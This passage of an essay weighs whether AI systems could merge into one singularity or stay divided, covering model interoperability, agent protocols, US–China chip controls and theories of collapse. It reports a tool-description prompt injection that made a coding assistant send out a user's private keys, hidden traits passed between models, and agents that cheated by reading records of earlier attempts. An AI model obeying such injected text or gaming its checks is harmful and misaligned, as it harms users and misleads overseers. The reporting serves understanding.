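A random guess among 8,192 passages would almost never be right, so even some of the weaker results are impressive. But the range for medical records shows that a translator can work very well on one subject and fail on another. Translators also need plenty of data. For one pair of networks, the translator was still right 81 percent of the time when one network's passages were cut from a million to 50,000, but only 1 percent of the time with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

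The experiment is good evidence against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim. A program can work out how to translate between two networks' embeddings of a passage, even when neither network can use the other's directly. But an embedding records roughly what a passage is about, so translating it doesn't give the second network the first one's skills.

### What passes between relatives

A network's skills depend on its parameters, which are easiest to combine with those of a closely related network. Huh and colleagues describe research in which engineers merged separately trained models of the same design and kept some of the abilities of each. Models of different designs are harder to merge because their parameters don't correspond.

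*Subliminal Learning* (2025) shows how much it matters that two models share an origin. Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy on 10,000 of the lists. The second copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward.

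The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did not pick up GPT-4.1 nano's preferences from the numbers that model generated. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, apparently because OpenAI had started training both from the same initial parameters. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject, even by a small step, tends to make it more like the other in general. A model that starts from different parameters learns only about numbers from imitating the numbers.

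A company whose agents are all copies of one model can therefore share what they learn in a way that a mixed group can't. But this can pass on faults as well as skills. In another test, the teacher was a model that had developed harmful behavior, and the student trained on its filtered numbers gave harmful answers too.

A model can learn from examples produced by a model from a different family. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own reasoning model, R1. One of the Qwen models then solved about 73 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, while Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size solved 50 percent. The student model learns from worked solutions, so it doesn't need to interpret the teacher's vectors.

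Internal incompatibility has therefore turned out to be a weaker barrier than Yudkowsky expected. Incompatible models can still pass knowledge to each other, but the owner of the receiving model has to pay for more training, and the owner of the teacher model has to allow the transfer or fail to prevent it.

### How agents talk to tools and to each other

AI systems can also work together without learning anything permanently. Two open protocols now do much of this work. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside data and programs. When a customer asks a shop's assistant where a parcel is, the exchange goes roughly like this:

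1. The assistant's application connects to the delivery company's MCP server, and the two agree on which version of the protocol and which features to use.
2. The application asks which tools are available. The server returns a list, with a description of each tool in ordinary language and the information it needs.
3. The application adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads.
4. The model requests the parcel-tracking tool and supplies the order number. The application sends the request to the server, often after checking that the user allows it.
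5. The server looks up the parcel and returns the result, which the application adds to the model's text so that it can answer the customer.

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let one AI agent hand a job to another. Each agent publishes a "card" at a web address, listing what it can do and how to contact it. A second agent reads the card and sends a task. The first agent can report progress, ask for missing information, and return a document or other result. The protocol's designers call these agents "opaque": neither has to reveal its memory, reasoning or tools. This should suit companies that want to trade without exposing their methods.

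Both protocols now belong to neutral bodies. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages open-source projects, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, that December. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A. This fits Hanson's expectation that commercial developers would try hard to match standards. Shared standards spare them from building a separate translator for every pair of systems.

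When Anthropic donated MCP, it reported more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the kits programmers use to work with the protocol. The downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. But within about a year, Anthropic's main rivals had adopted MCP in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. More than 150 organizations supported A2A within its first few months, although an organization can endorse a standard without using it much.

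One weakness of the protocols is that they standardize the form of a message but not its meaning. If one agent reports revenue before refunds and another expects revenue after refunds, the second agent will receive the wrong figure even though MCP transmitted it correctly. Another weakness is that tool descriptions and results take up space in the text the model has to read. In an example from Anthropic's engineers, an agent needed 150,000 tokens (pieces of text) when it called tools directly, but only 2,000 when it wrote a program to call them.

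The worst weakness is that a model reads instructions and data in the same stream of text. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs built a tool that was supposedly for adding two numbers. Its description contained a hidden instruction to read the user's private keys and send them along with the sum, and a popular coding assistant did so. Later that year, researchers found that an MCP server for sending email had begun to copy every message to an outside address. Its earlier versions had been harmless, so a check at installation would not have caught the change.

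### Why a message isn't a merger

A language model's text carries much less information than the internal state that produced it. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, chooses each token from about 128,000 possibilities, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits. The model computes that choice from a vector of 8,192 numbers, which at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, more than 7,000 times as much. Much of the vector is probably redundant or useless to another model, so converting it to text loses less useful information than these figures imply, but the loss is still large.

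A message also affects the receiving model only while it is in the model's context. If an agent explains a new chemical process to another company's agent, the second agent can use the explanation for that job. Its parameters don't change, so someone has to supply the explanation again next time. If the two models' parameters had merged, both could use the process in every later conversation without being given the explanation again.

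Engineers have begun to connect models more directly than through text. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one language model's working memory into a form that a different model could use. The pair answered questions about 3 to 5 percent more accurately than when they communicated in text, and about twice as fast. The accuracy gain is modest, and the converter has to learn from both models' internal states, which competing laboratories don't usually show each other. Still, the result weakens the argument that designs as different as today's can never be linked except through language.

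Text may also be good enough for AI systems to work together. When Google (2026) had a team of agents build an operating system, the agents coordinated largely through written reports and files, even though they all ran on the same model. Once the coordinating agent had started a certain number of helpers, it wrote all the information it had into files, started a successor and shut itself down. The successor read the files and continued the work. A team of models from several companies could hand over work in the same way, though it might lose time to misunderstandings.

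### An operating system for $917

That demonstration, in May 2026, is a more direct test of the claim that software is too difficult to rebuild. Google's team of 93 agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the company's cheaper models. The agents made 15,314 requests to the model and processed more than 2.6 billion tokens, which would have cost an outside customer $916.92. The work took 12 hours, according to a Google post quoted in mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026). The resulting operating system could manage memory, store files, respond to a keyboard and run a version of the video game Doom.

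Google gave the agents different jobs. One took the request and oversaw the project, another divided up the work, and others planned, programmed, reviewed and tested. An "auditor" looked for cheating, because language models sometimes fake a result when a task is too hard. In an earlier run, the agents had finished suspiciously fast, and staff discovered that the agents had been reading the records of previous attempts.

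Google said the operating system came from "a single prompt" with no human correction. Three days later, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues called that description misleading in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), because Google also mentioned prompts of "many thousands of lines". In context, Google seems to have meant the instructions for organizing the team of agents, so the request for an operating system may still have been short. But people wrote those instructions, and outsiders can't tell how closely they were tailored to this task.

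Rabanser and colleagues also pointed out that Google never defined human intervention. It didn't say how many attempts had failed, whether anyone had restarted the final run or approved any of its steps, or whether an agent had asked a person for help. Building a simple operating system is a common student project with many examples online, but Google reported no check for copied code and did not publish the code, the prompt or the logs. The critics still thought the experiment added to the evidence that teams of agents can work for a long time on some tasks with little or no help, and they praised Google for disclosing the cost.

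The new operating system's $917 cost matters more to the incompatibility argument than the system itself. The system was much smaller than Linux and lacked many ordinary features, including support for decimal arithmetic and protection between programs. It also couldn't run programs written for other systems, so cheap software could increase fragmentation as easily as reduce it. Migration, in which agents move existing programs from one system to another, is a better test of whether AI can overcome incompatibility.

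### Moving programs between chips and languages

For most of Google's history, its data centers used chips based on x86, the design that Intel introduced in the 1970s. Google now also uses its own chips based on the rival Arm design, which need different machine instructions. By late 2025, it had adapted about 30,000 programs to run on both.

*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) analyzed nearly 40,000 code changes from this project. Most of the work was tedious fixes to tests that assumed the old chips and to old build scripts and settings. Google's engineers had expected the trouble to come from deep differences between the chips, such as small discrepancies in arithmetic. Google then gave an AI agent 245 changes that people had already dealt with, to see whether it could repair the failures itself. It succeeded about 30 percent of the time, which is useful but far from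 automatic conversion. That test was more than a year ago, and agents have improved a great deal since.

In an experiment at Anthropic in February 2026, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a new compiler (the program that turns code into a chip's own instructions) for the language C. After two weeks and about $20,000, the compiler had 100,000 lines and could compile a working version of Linux for three incompatible chip designs. It still relied on an existing compiler for a small part of the x86 startup code, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Even so, a single researcher got a compiler for three kinds of chip for less than a few months of a programmer's time would cost.

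AI can also translate programs between programming languages. The same month, Andreas Kling, who leads the independent web browser Ladybird, used AI coding tools to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The translation took two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of code. Kling estimated that it would have taken him several months by hand. The new code produced exactly the same output as the old and passed every test the old code had passed. Kling chose what to translate and in what order, and guided the tools with hundreds of small prompts.

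These jobs suit AI because an agent can check its translation against the old program. If the two behave differently, the agent can detect the mistake and try again. By testing its work thousands of times, it can correct many of the single-character errors that Lanier worried could bring down a whole program. Testing works less well when nobody knows what the old system is supposed to do, or when a failure appears only in use, as it might in a hospital or a power station. It also can't settle which of two companies' definitions of a customer is right.

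Migration tools aren't much help in joining two AI models, because no existing system shows how the combined model should behave. But an owner who replaces both models with a new one, as Google did with Gemini, could use these tools to move the surrounding software to it.

### Reasons to keep systems apart

As connections become cheaper, security becomes a more important reason to avoid them. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how an AI tool can help an attacker move from one part of a company to another.

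*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack took five months. In June, an engineer on Binance's digital wallet team downloaded a developer tool that contained malicious code. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They invented a company, interviewed him several times, and gave him a coding test that infected his computer.

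On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

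Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps relied on familiar methods and weaknesses, including a fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". The case doesn't prove that AI made the theft possible, but it does show that an attacker can use a company's own AI tool to help move through its systems.

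The cost of such routes grows quickly with the number of systems they connect. Suppose ten companies each have a 2 percent chance of a break-in every year, and each would lose $1 billion if it happened. If their systems are separate, their combined expected loss is $200 million a year. If a break-in at any one of them exposes all ten, the chance that they all lose their money is about 18 percent a year, and the expected loss rises to about $1.8 billion. The connection would have to be worth about $1.6 billion a year to make up for the added risk. Strict permissions could greatly reduce the expected loss. If each break-in spread to only one other company, it would be about $400 million.

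Deeper connections are harder to check. A company can inspect a request to track a parcel, but it can't easily inspect a rival's vectors or parameters for a hidden fault, and the owl experiment shows that even harmless-looking numbers can carry a fault between related models. Translation also threatens privacy. A stolen collection of embeddings from an unknown model used to be nearly useless, but Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of a sample of 50 corporate emails and recovered information from as many as 80 percent of them. Better converters remove the protection that incompatibility had accidentally given those emails.

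Security is a less clear reason to merge owners than trade secrets are. Binance owned both the AI tool and the computers that the attackers reached with it, so common ownership did not make the connection safe. A careful owner of the world's only superintelligent system might still divide it into compartments so that one corrupted part could not take over the rest.

The technical argument against a unified singularity is therefore much weaker than it was when Lanier made it. Today's systems can already exchange messages and be used to train one another, and agents are making it cheaper to rewrite the software that connects them. Combining the internal knowledge of two finished models with different designs is still the hardest part, though an owner of both can often replace them instead. Where AI systems stay separate, the main reason will probably be that their owners don't trust each other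 or the connection.

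## Whether rival economic blocs would divide it

Governments can keep AI systems apart even when their owners want to connect them. The United States limits the chips that Chinese companies can use, and China limits some materials that chipmakers need and has begun to control how its AI technology leaves the country. So far the split is deepest in chips, while models and research still move between the two countries, often within months.

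### Two technology stacks

| Layer | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, Google and Amazon designs, mostly made in Taiwan | Huawei's Ascend line and several smaller designers |
| Chip software | Mainly Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN and MindSpore, among others |
| Models | Claude, GPT and Gemini, which their owners keep closed | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and others, many with open weights |
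| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The owner of a closed model only sells access to it.

Lock-in is strongest in chip software, which translates a model's arithmetic into instructions for a particular chip. For years, engineers tuned most of the programs that run large models for Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei then had to adapt them to its own chips, as Chu (2026) explains in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its low-level tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as a trade between Huawei, which has chips but no leading laboratory to prove them on, and DeepSeek, which has models but can't buy the computing power it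 needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027.

Developers are also building software to connect otherwise incompatible chips and programs. Huawei wrote a plug-in that lets its Ascend chips run vLLM, a popular program that began at an American university and is used to run language models. FlagOS, a set of programs from a Beijing research institute, works with 35 chips from 21 makers, and engineers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

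The American government also wants other countries to build on American technology. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a program to promote "full-stack" exports, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centers, models, security and applications. This strategy makes sense because every country that builds on CUDA gives programmers another reason to write for it. But the government has not pursued it consistently. On November 20, 2026, Trump said that his administration would keep data centers from moving abroad, where he thought China would end up with them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). He threatened heavy penalties for companies that moved them but gave no details, and said he had not briefed his officials.

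### What each side withholds

The United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China since 2022. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened this a little by letting officials consider sales of certain chips case by case. One condition in the Federal Register is that a company may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as it ships to American customers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the third quarter but has now stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

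Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores almost 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the limit, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

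The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian firm may therefore wait for a license for its data center's chips while an American cloud company builds a data center nearby. This keeps the chips with American companies but gives Brazil a reason to look for another supplier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip factories must also presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted, and that they now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

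China's strongest counter-controls concern raw materials:

- Since April 2025, exporters have needed licenses for seven rare earths, some of them essential for powerful magnets. These licenses are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).
- China announced much broader controls in October 2025 but suspended them after trade talks. The suspension now runs to January 10, 2027.
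- A ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use, is on hold until January 27, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exports to American military users remains, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes.

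China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but a company would need permission to install restricted technology on servers abroad. Anything already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licenses. The rules are not yet final. Meanwhile, DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration they need to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

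Governments also use these controls as leverage in negotiations, which makes the controls hard to forecast. China has twice chosen a two-month extension over a settlement. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule took effect, but did not resolve the chip dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In September, however, they had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

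### Chinese models on Chinese chips

Whether China could have its own complete stack depends mainly on training. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of data, which takes the most computing power, then post-train it to follow instructions, and finally run it for users. Chinese chips have handled the last stage for some time. But according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), as recently as mid-June 2026 nobody was known to have pre-trained a top Chinese model on them.

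Since then the list has grown quickly:

| Model | Company | Work done on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | All training, on about 50,000 chips |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | All training, on 8,192 Huawei chips, and running |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training |
| Spark-X2.6 | iFlytek | Training and running |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model | DeepSeek | Post-training by a Huawei-led team, on 1,000 chips |
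| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Running, for paying customers |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | Running, during its test period |

The largest of the models trained entirely on Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. Shen (2026) reports in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* that it has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's flagship. Parameter count does not measure ability. The China Telecom and ByteDance entries come from Chi and Xu, and the iFlytek entry comes from Zhang (2026), *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*. The post-training run comes from James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The last two entries come from TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is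 Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Most of this information is based on what the companies or Chinese officials say about their own work.

None of it shows that Chinese chips can produce a model as good as the best American ones. A better test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces this to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources, so the plan could easily change. The shortage of computing power is still a serious problem. MiniMax's founder blamed it after giving the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100.

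As these companies adapt to Chinese hardware, the stacks could diverge further. Ascend chips are strong at some kinds of arithmetic and weaker at others, so China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chips and trained it 15 to 30 percent faster. Chinese developers used to finish a model and then move it to domestic chips, but now they consider the chip's memory while they design the model. If this continues, differences in hardware will lead to differences in the models, which would make it harder to combine their parameters but no harder for them to exchange text.

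### What a split would cost

In 2023, the International Monetary Fund estimated that fragmented trade could cost between 0.2 and 7 percent of world output in the long run, and that some countries could lose 8 to 12 percent of their output if technology split as well. In January 2025, the World Economic Forum estimated that a fragmented financial system could cost up to 5 percent of world output. That April, the head of the World Trade Organization warned that dividing the world economy into two blocs could cost nearly 7 percent in the long run.

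The estimates vary so much partly because they assume different splits and partly because they make different assumptions about how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Economists usually start with a model of the whole world economy, raise the cost of trade between the blocs, and let prices adjust until supply meets demand again. In a large family of these models, the effect on a country's income depends on only two numbers, as Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare showed in 2012:

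income after ÷ income before = (home share before ÷ home share after)^(1/ε)

A country's home share is the part of its spending that goes to its own products. The elasticity ε measures how readily buyers switch suppliers. If ε is 4, making imports 1 percent more expensive reduces them by about 4 percent relative to home purchases. If a split raises the home share from 75 to 85 percent, the country loses 3.1 percent of its income when ε is 4 and 6.1 percent when ε is 2. Leading AI chips are hard to replace, so the lower elasticity is probably the better guide for them, at least in the first years.

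This calculation leaves out the spread of ideas. Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers included it in a 2022 study for the World Trade Organization, using a model in which firms learn from the foreign goods they buy. In this model, splitting the world into an eastern and a western bloc reduced welfare in some regions by as much as 12 percent. Poorer regions lost the most because they had the most to learn. The losses were much smaller when the model excluded the spread of ideas.

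For a singularity, the size of the loss matters less than whether it happens once or keeps growing. Suppose world output grows by 3 percent a year and a split destroys 7 percent of it once. Output needs ln(1/0.93) ÷ ln(1.03), or about 2.5 years, to make up the loss, and from then on the economy reaches every level 2.5 years late. If the split instead lowers growth from 3 to 2.5 percent, the damage is smaller at first but compounds:

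| Years after the split | One-time loss of 7% | Growth of 2.5% instead of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% poorer, 2.5 years late | 4.7% poorer, 2 years late |
| 30 | 7% poorer, 2.5 years late | 13.6% poorer, 5.9 years late |
| 100 | 7% poorer, 2.5 years late | 38.5% poorer, 19.7 years late |

The International Monetary Fund's range estimates how much lower output would be, not how much slower it would grow. If AI progress simply followed output, even the worst case would delay a singularity by a few years rather than prevent it. A lasting cut in growth would be more serious, and Góes and Bekkers give a reason to expect one for as long as ideas stop crossing the border. But their model assumes that ideas spread through traded goods, and AI researchers learn much of what they get from each other through papers and files, which tariffs don't stop.

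### A lag of several months

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is the most direct evidence of how well ideas still spread between the two countries. At the end of 2023, the best American model beat the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, according to Stanford's AI Index. A year later the difference was 0.3 points. Much of that narrowing happened because the leading models had little room left to improve on the test, so the followers could catch up on it without catching up in general.

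The gap between American and Chinese AI is better measured in time. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that China had taken an average of seven months to match each new American level since 2023, with individual lags of four to 14 months. In November, US senators cited estimates of six to nine months, according to EconoTimes. The lag has therefore been fairly steady for three years, although these figures cover only public models. If progress speeds up, even a steady lag will mean a growing difference in ability.

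The best Chinese models have mostly had open weights and the best American ones have not, so the national gap is also roughly the gap between open and closed models. Several channels keep it from widening:

- **Published research.** Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. DeepSeek has published many of its own methods, so knowledge also flows the other way.
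- **Open weights.** Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese laboratories have also built on Meta's Llama.
- **Other models' outputs.** In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training.
- **Smuggling.** The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000.
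- **Staff.** Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 authors of DeepSeek's papers. About a quarter had studied or worked in the United States at some point, but more than half had never left China to do either.

Nobody has measured how much each channel contributes. The figures for DeepSeek's staff suggest that China doesn't depend heavily on people returning from America. Copying outputs can help a follower get close to the leader, but it works less well for overtaking, because the follower needs something better to copy. This may be why the lag has neither closed nor grown much. If so, a faster leader would also speed up its followers, making it harder for one bloc to get far ahead than the controls alone would suggest.

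### Two systems, one winner or a connected world

People draw three different conclusions from this evidence. The closest to the skeptics' argument is that the blocs will produce two or more separate systems. Each bloc would have its own chips and software, none would trust another's machines with anything important, and no company could use its money to expand from one bloc into another. The controls make this plausible, and China's progress with domestic chips makes it more plausible, because a bloc without working chips and software of its own would eventually have to use another's.

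Even so, the same rivalry could unify each bloc. An official who fears losing to China may be more willing to let two American laboratories merge. In China, chipmakers, model developers and state-owned companies already design their products to work together. The world would still be divided, but two highly integrated systems would be much closer to unity than hundreds of competing ones.

Others think rivalry will speed up development and let one side win. Kennedy's race with the Soviet Union more than quadrupled NASA's budget between 1961 and 1964. Export controls can also speed up development in the country they target. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) expect American pressure to speed China's move to domestic chips. MiniMax's founder said that redesigning M4 around the shortage of computing power had made it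 55 times more efficient in two months.

But rivals also duplicate each other's work. In the growth equation that Sandberg discussed, if two blocs began with the same knowledge, shared nothing new, and each did half of the research, each would take twice as long as an undivided world to reach any given level. Rivalry would have to double the world's total research to cancel that delay. Because discoveries now cross the border within months, the actual delay is shorter, and a smaller increase in research would offset it. The economist Gary Ng described a similar trade-off in Shen's June article: relying on domestic suppliers may slow Chinese laboratories down for now, but it gives the country a complete supply chain, which few others have.

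Faster development also doesn't determine who wins. A lead of six to nine months might be decisive if growth became hyperbolic, but only if the leader could prevent copying and theft, which has proved difficult over the past three years. A government that expected to lose could use force, for example against the other side's chip supplies.

The third view is that open models will keep the world technically connected whatever governments do. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 while China's proposed export controls were still open for comment. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. An American company can adapt it, run it on Nvidia chips and publish findings that Chinese researchers can then use.

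At present, this view fits AI models better than chips. The division into blocs has made a single owner or a single world government less likely, but it has done much less to stop knowledge from passing between the blocs. That exchange is uneven, because Chinese laboratories publish their models, while knowledge of the best American models reaches China mainly through papers and answers copied from those models.

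Several developments over the next year or two would help show which view is right. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Huawei's chips and the lag stays near seven months, a separate Chinese system will look sustainable. If the lag grows to 18 months, chips matter more than shared ideas, and an American win becomes more likely. An even more informative test would come if American laboratories managed to stop the copying of their models' answers. The lag would then grow if Chinese laboratories had depended on copying, and stay the same if they could keep up on their own. Finally, if companies in Brazil or Malaysia routinely run Chinese models on American chips, or American software on Chinese ones, that would show that buyers can mix layers from the two stacks and don't have to choose between them.

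The most important evidence will be whether laboratories keep releasing their strongest models. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released. A government is most likely to restrict access when it thinks a model could decide the contest between blocs, so the blocs could stop sharing open-weight models just as a singularity begins.

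## Whether social breakdown would come first

A war between the United States and China, a slow decline of government and industry, a financial crash or a political decision could stop AI development before any machine became superintelligent. Few people deny that such a breakdown is possible, so the argument depends on when it would come and how far it would spread. A collapse two hundred years from now would probably come too late to matter, and if a disaster spared even one capable country, that country could continue the work.

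### Tainter's theory of collapse

In *Social complexity and sustainability*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter (2006) defined collapse as the rapid loss of an established level of social, political or economic complexity. In his theory, societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They create offices, train specialists and write rules, all of which require labor, money or energy. Because people first try the solutions that need the fewest resources, later ones tend to bring less benefit for the resources they use.

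In a hypothetical example, a society with C units of complexity gains 20√C units of resources from that complexity and uses C units to maintain it. At 100 units of complexity, it gains 200 and uses 100, leaving a surplus of 100. At 361, it gains 380 and uses 361, leaving only 19. A plague or invasion that consumed 20 units of resources would exceed the more complex society's surplus, while the simpler society could absorb five such disasters.

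Tainter found diminishing returns in farming, education and medicine. The basic research behind penicillin, for example, cost no more than $20,000, but curing the diseases tackled later cost far more. He measured the productivity of American health care as life expectancy divided by the share of national output spent on health, and found that it fell nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Spending can double much more easily than lifespan can, so the ratio would fall even if every extra dollar were well spent.

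Rome is his main example of collapse. In 64 AD, Nero began debasing the main coin to cover extraordinary expenses, cutting its silver from 98 to 93 percent, and two centuries later the currency was worthless. After nearly falling apart in the third century, the empire doubled its army and raised taxes so high that peasants abandoned their land. Eventually it could not pay its Germanic troops, and they overthrew the last emperor in Italy in 476, about four centuries after the debasement began.

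Other societies avoided breakdown. Several European states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700 and gained little lasting security, but resources from colonies and later fossil fuels sustained the competition. Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, therefore recommended developing more energy to support problem-solving.

AI might help in the same way as a new fuel. If machines can do research much more cheaply than people, they counteract the falling returns that Tainter saw in science. But they also add complexity, including a very long supply chain and data centers that use a lot of power. His theory therefore doesn't settle whether AI would hasten a collapse or prevent one. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) also points out that his theory has many competitors.

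### The Wheel of Time

In his 2007 talk, Vinge supposed that the singularity had failed for lack of good software, and described three futures that might follow. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress revives the Cold War's nuclear standoff, and civilization destroys itself in a single afternoon. In "The Golden Age", a smaller population lives well for thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries alternate, and archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" become heroes because they can recover lost tools.

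Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was the most probable of the three scenarios. He admitted that people know almost nothing about how deep such cycles would be or how long they would last, except that the worst could probably kill everyone.

In Vinge's scenarios, the singularity fails first and the disasters come later. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, a singularity might have cured the environmental stress that leads to nuclear war. His Wheel of Time scenario is therefore weak support for the claim that breakdown will prevent a singularity.

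Vinge's view that a singularity was still the most likely outcome short of catastrophe does not imply that a singularity was more likely than catastrophe. Someone who gave catastrophe a 60 percent chance, a singularity 30 percent and everything else 10 percent could hold the same view.

A civilization that keeps recovering also gets more than one attempt at a singularity. If each cycle had a one-in-five chance of producing one, the chance of at least one in ten cycles would be 89 percent. Later attempts might be harder, though, because earlier civilizations would have used up the most accessible coal, oil and metals.

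### What each kind of breakdown would stop

| Breakdown | What stops | What carries on | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Research, chipmaking and the institutions that pay for them | Some books, files and skills | Generations or centuries |
| Major war | Much of the supply of new chips | Data centers outside the fighting | Several years, perhaps more than ten |
| Financial bust | New construction and unprofitable projects | Trained models and finished buildings | A few years |
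| Organized refusal | Whatever voters or governments forbid | Work in places that still allow it | As long as the refusal lasts |

One kind of breakdown can lead to another. A nuclear war could cause a collapse, and a conventional war would probably cause a financial bust. A bust alone would probably do AI the least lasting harm. A government can also refuse to continue with a technology that works, as the United States did when it cancelled the last Apollo landings, but a later government can reverse that decision.

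### The few companies behind an AI chip

War is a particular danger because so few companies can make an advanced AI chip. A chip from Nvidia or Google goes through roughly these steps:

1. Engineers design the circuits, mostly with software from Cadence and Synopsys.
2. A factory prints the circuits on silicon wafers, using machines that work with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.
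3. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, runs most of the factories that can do this printing for the best chips.
4. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the chip data quickly enough to keep it busy.
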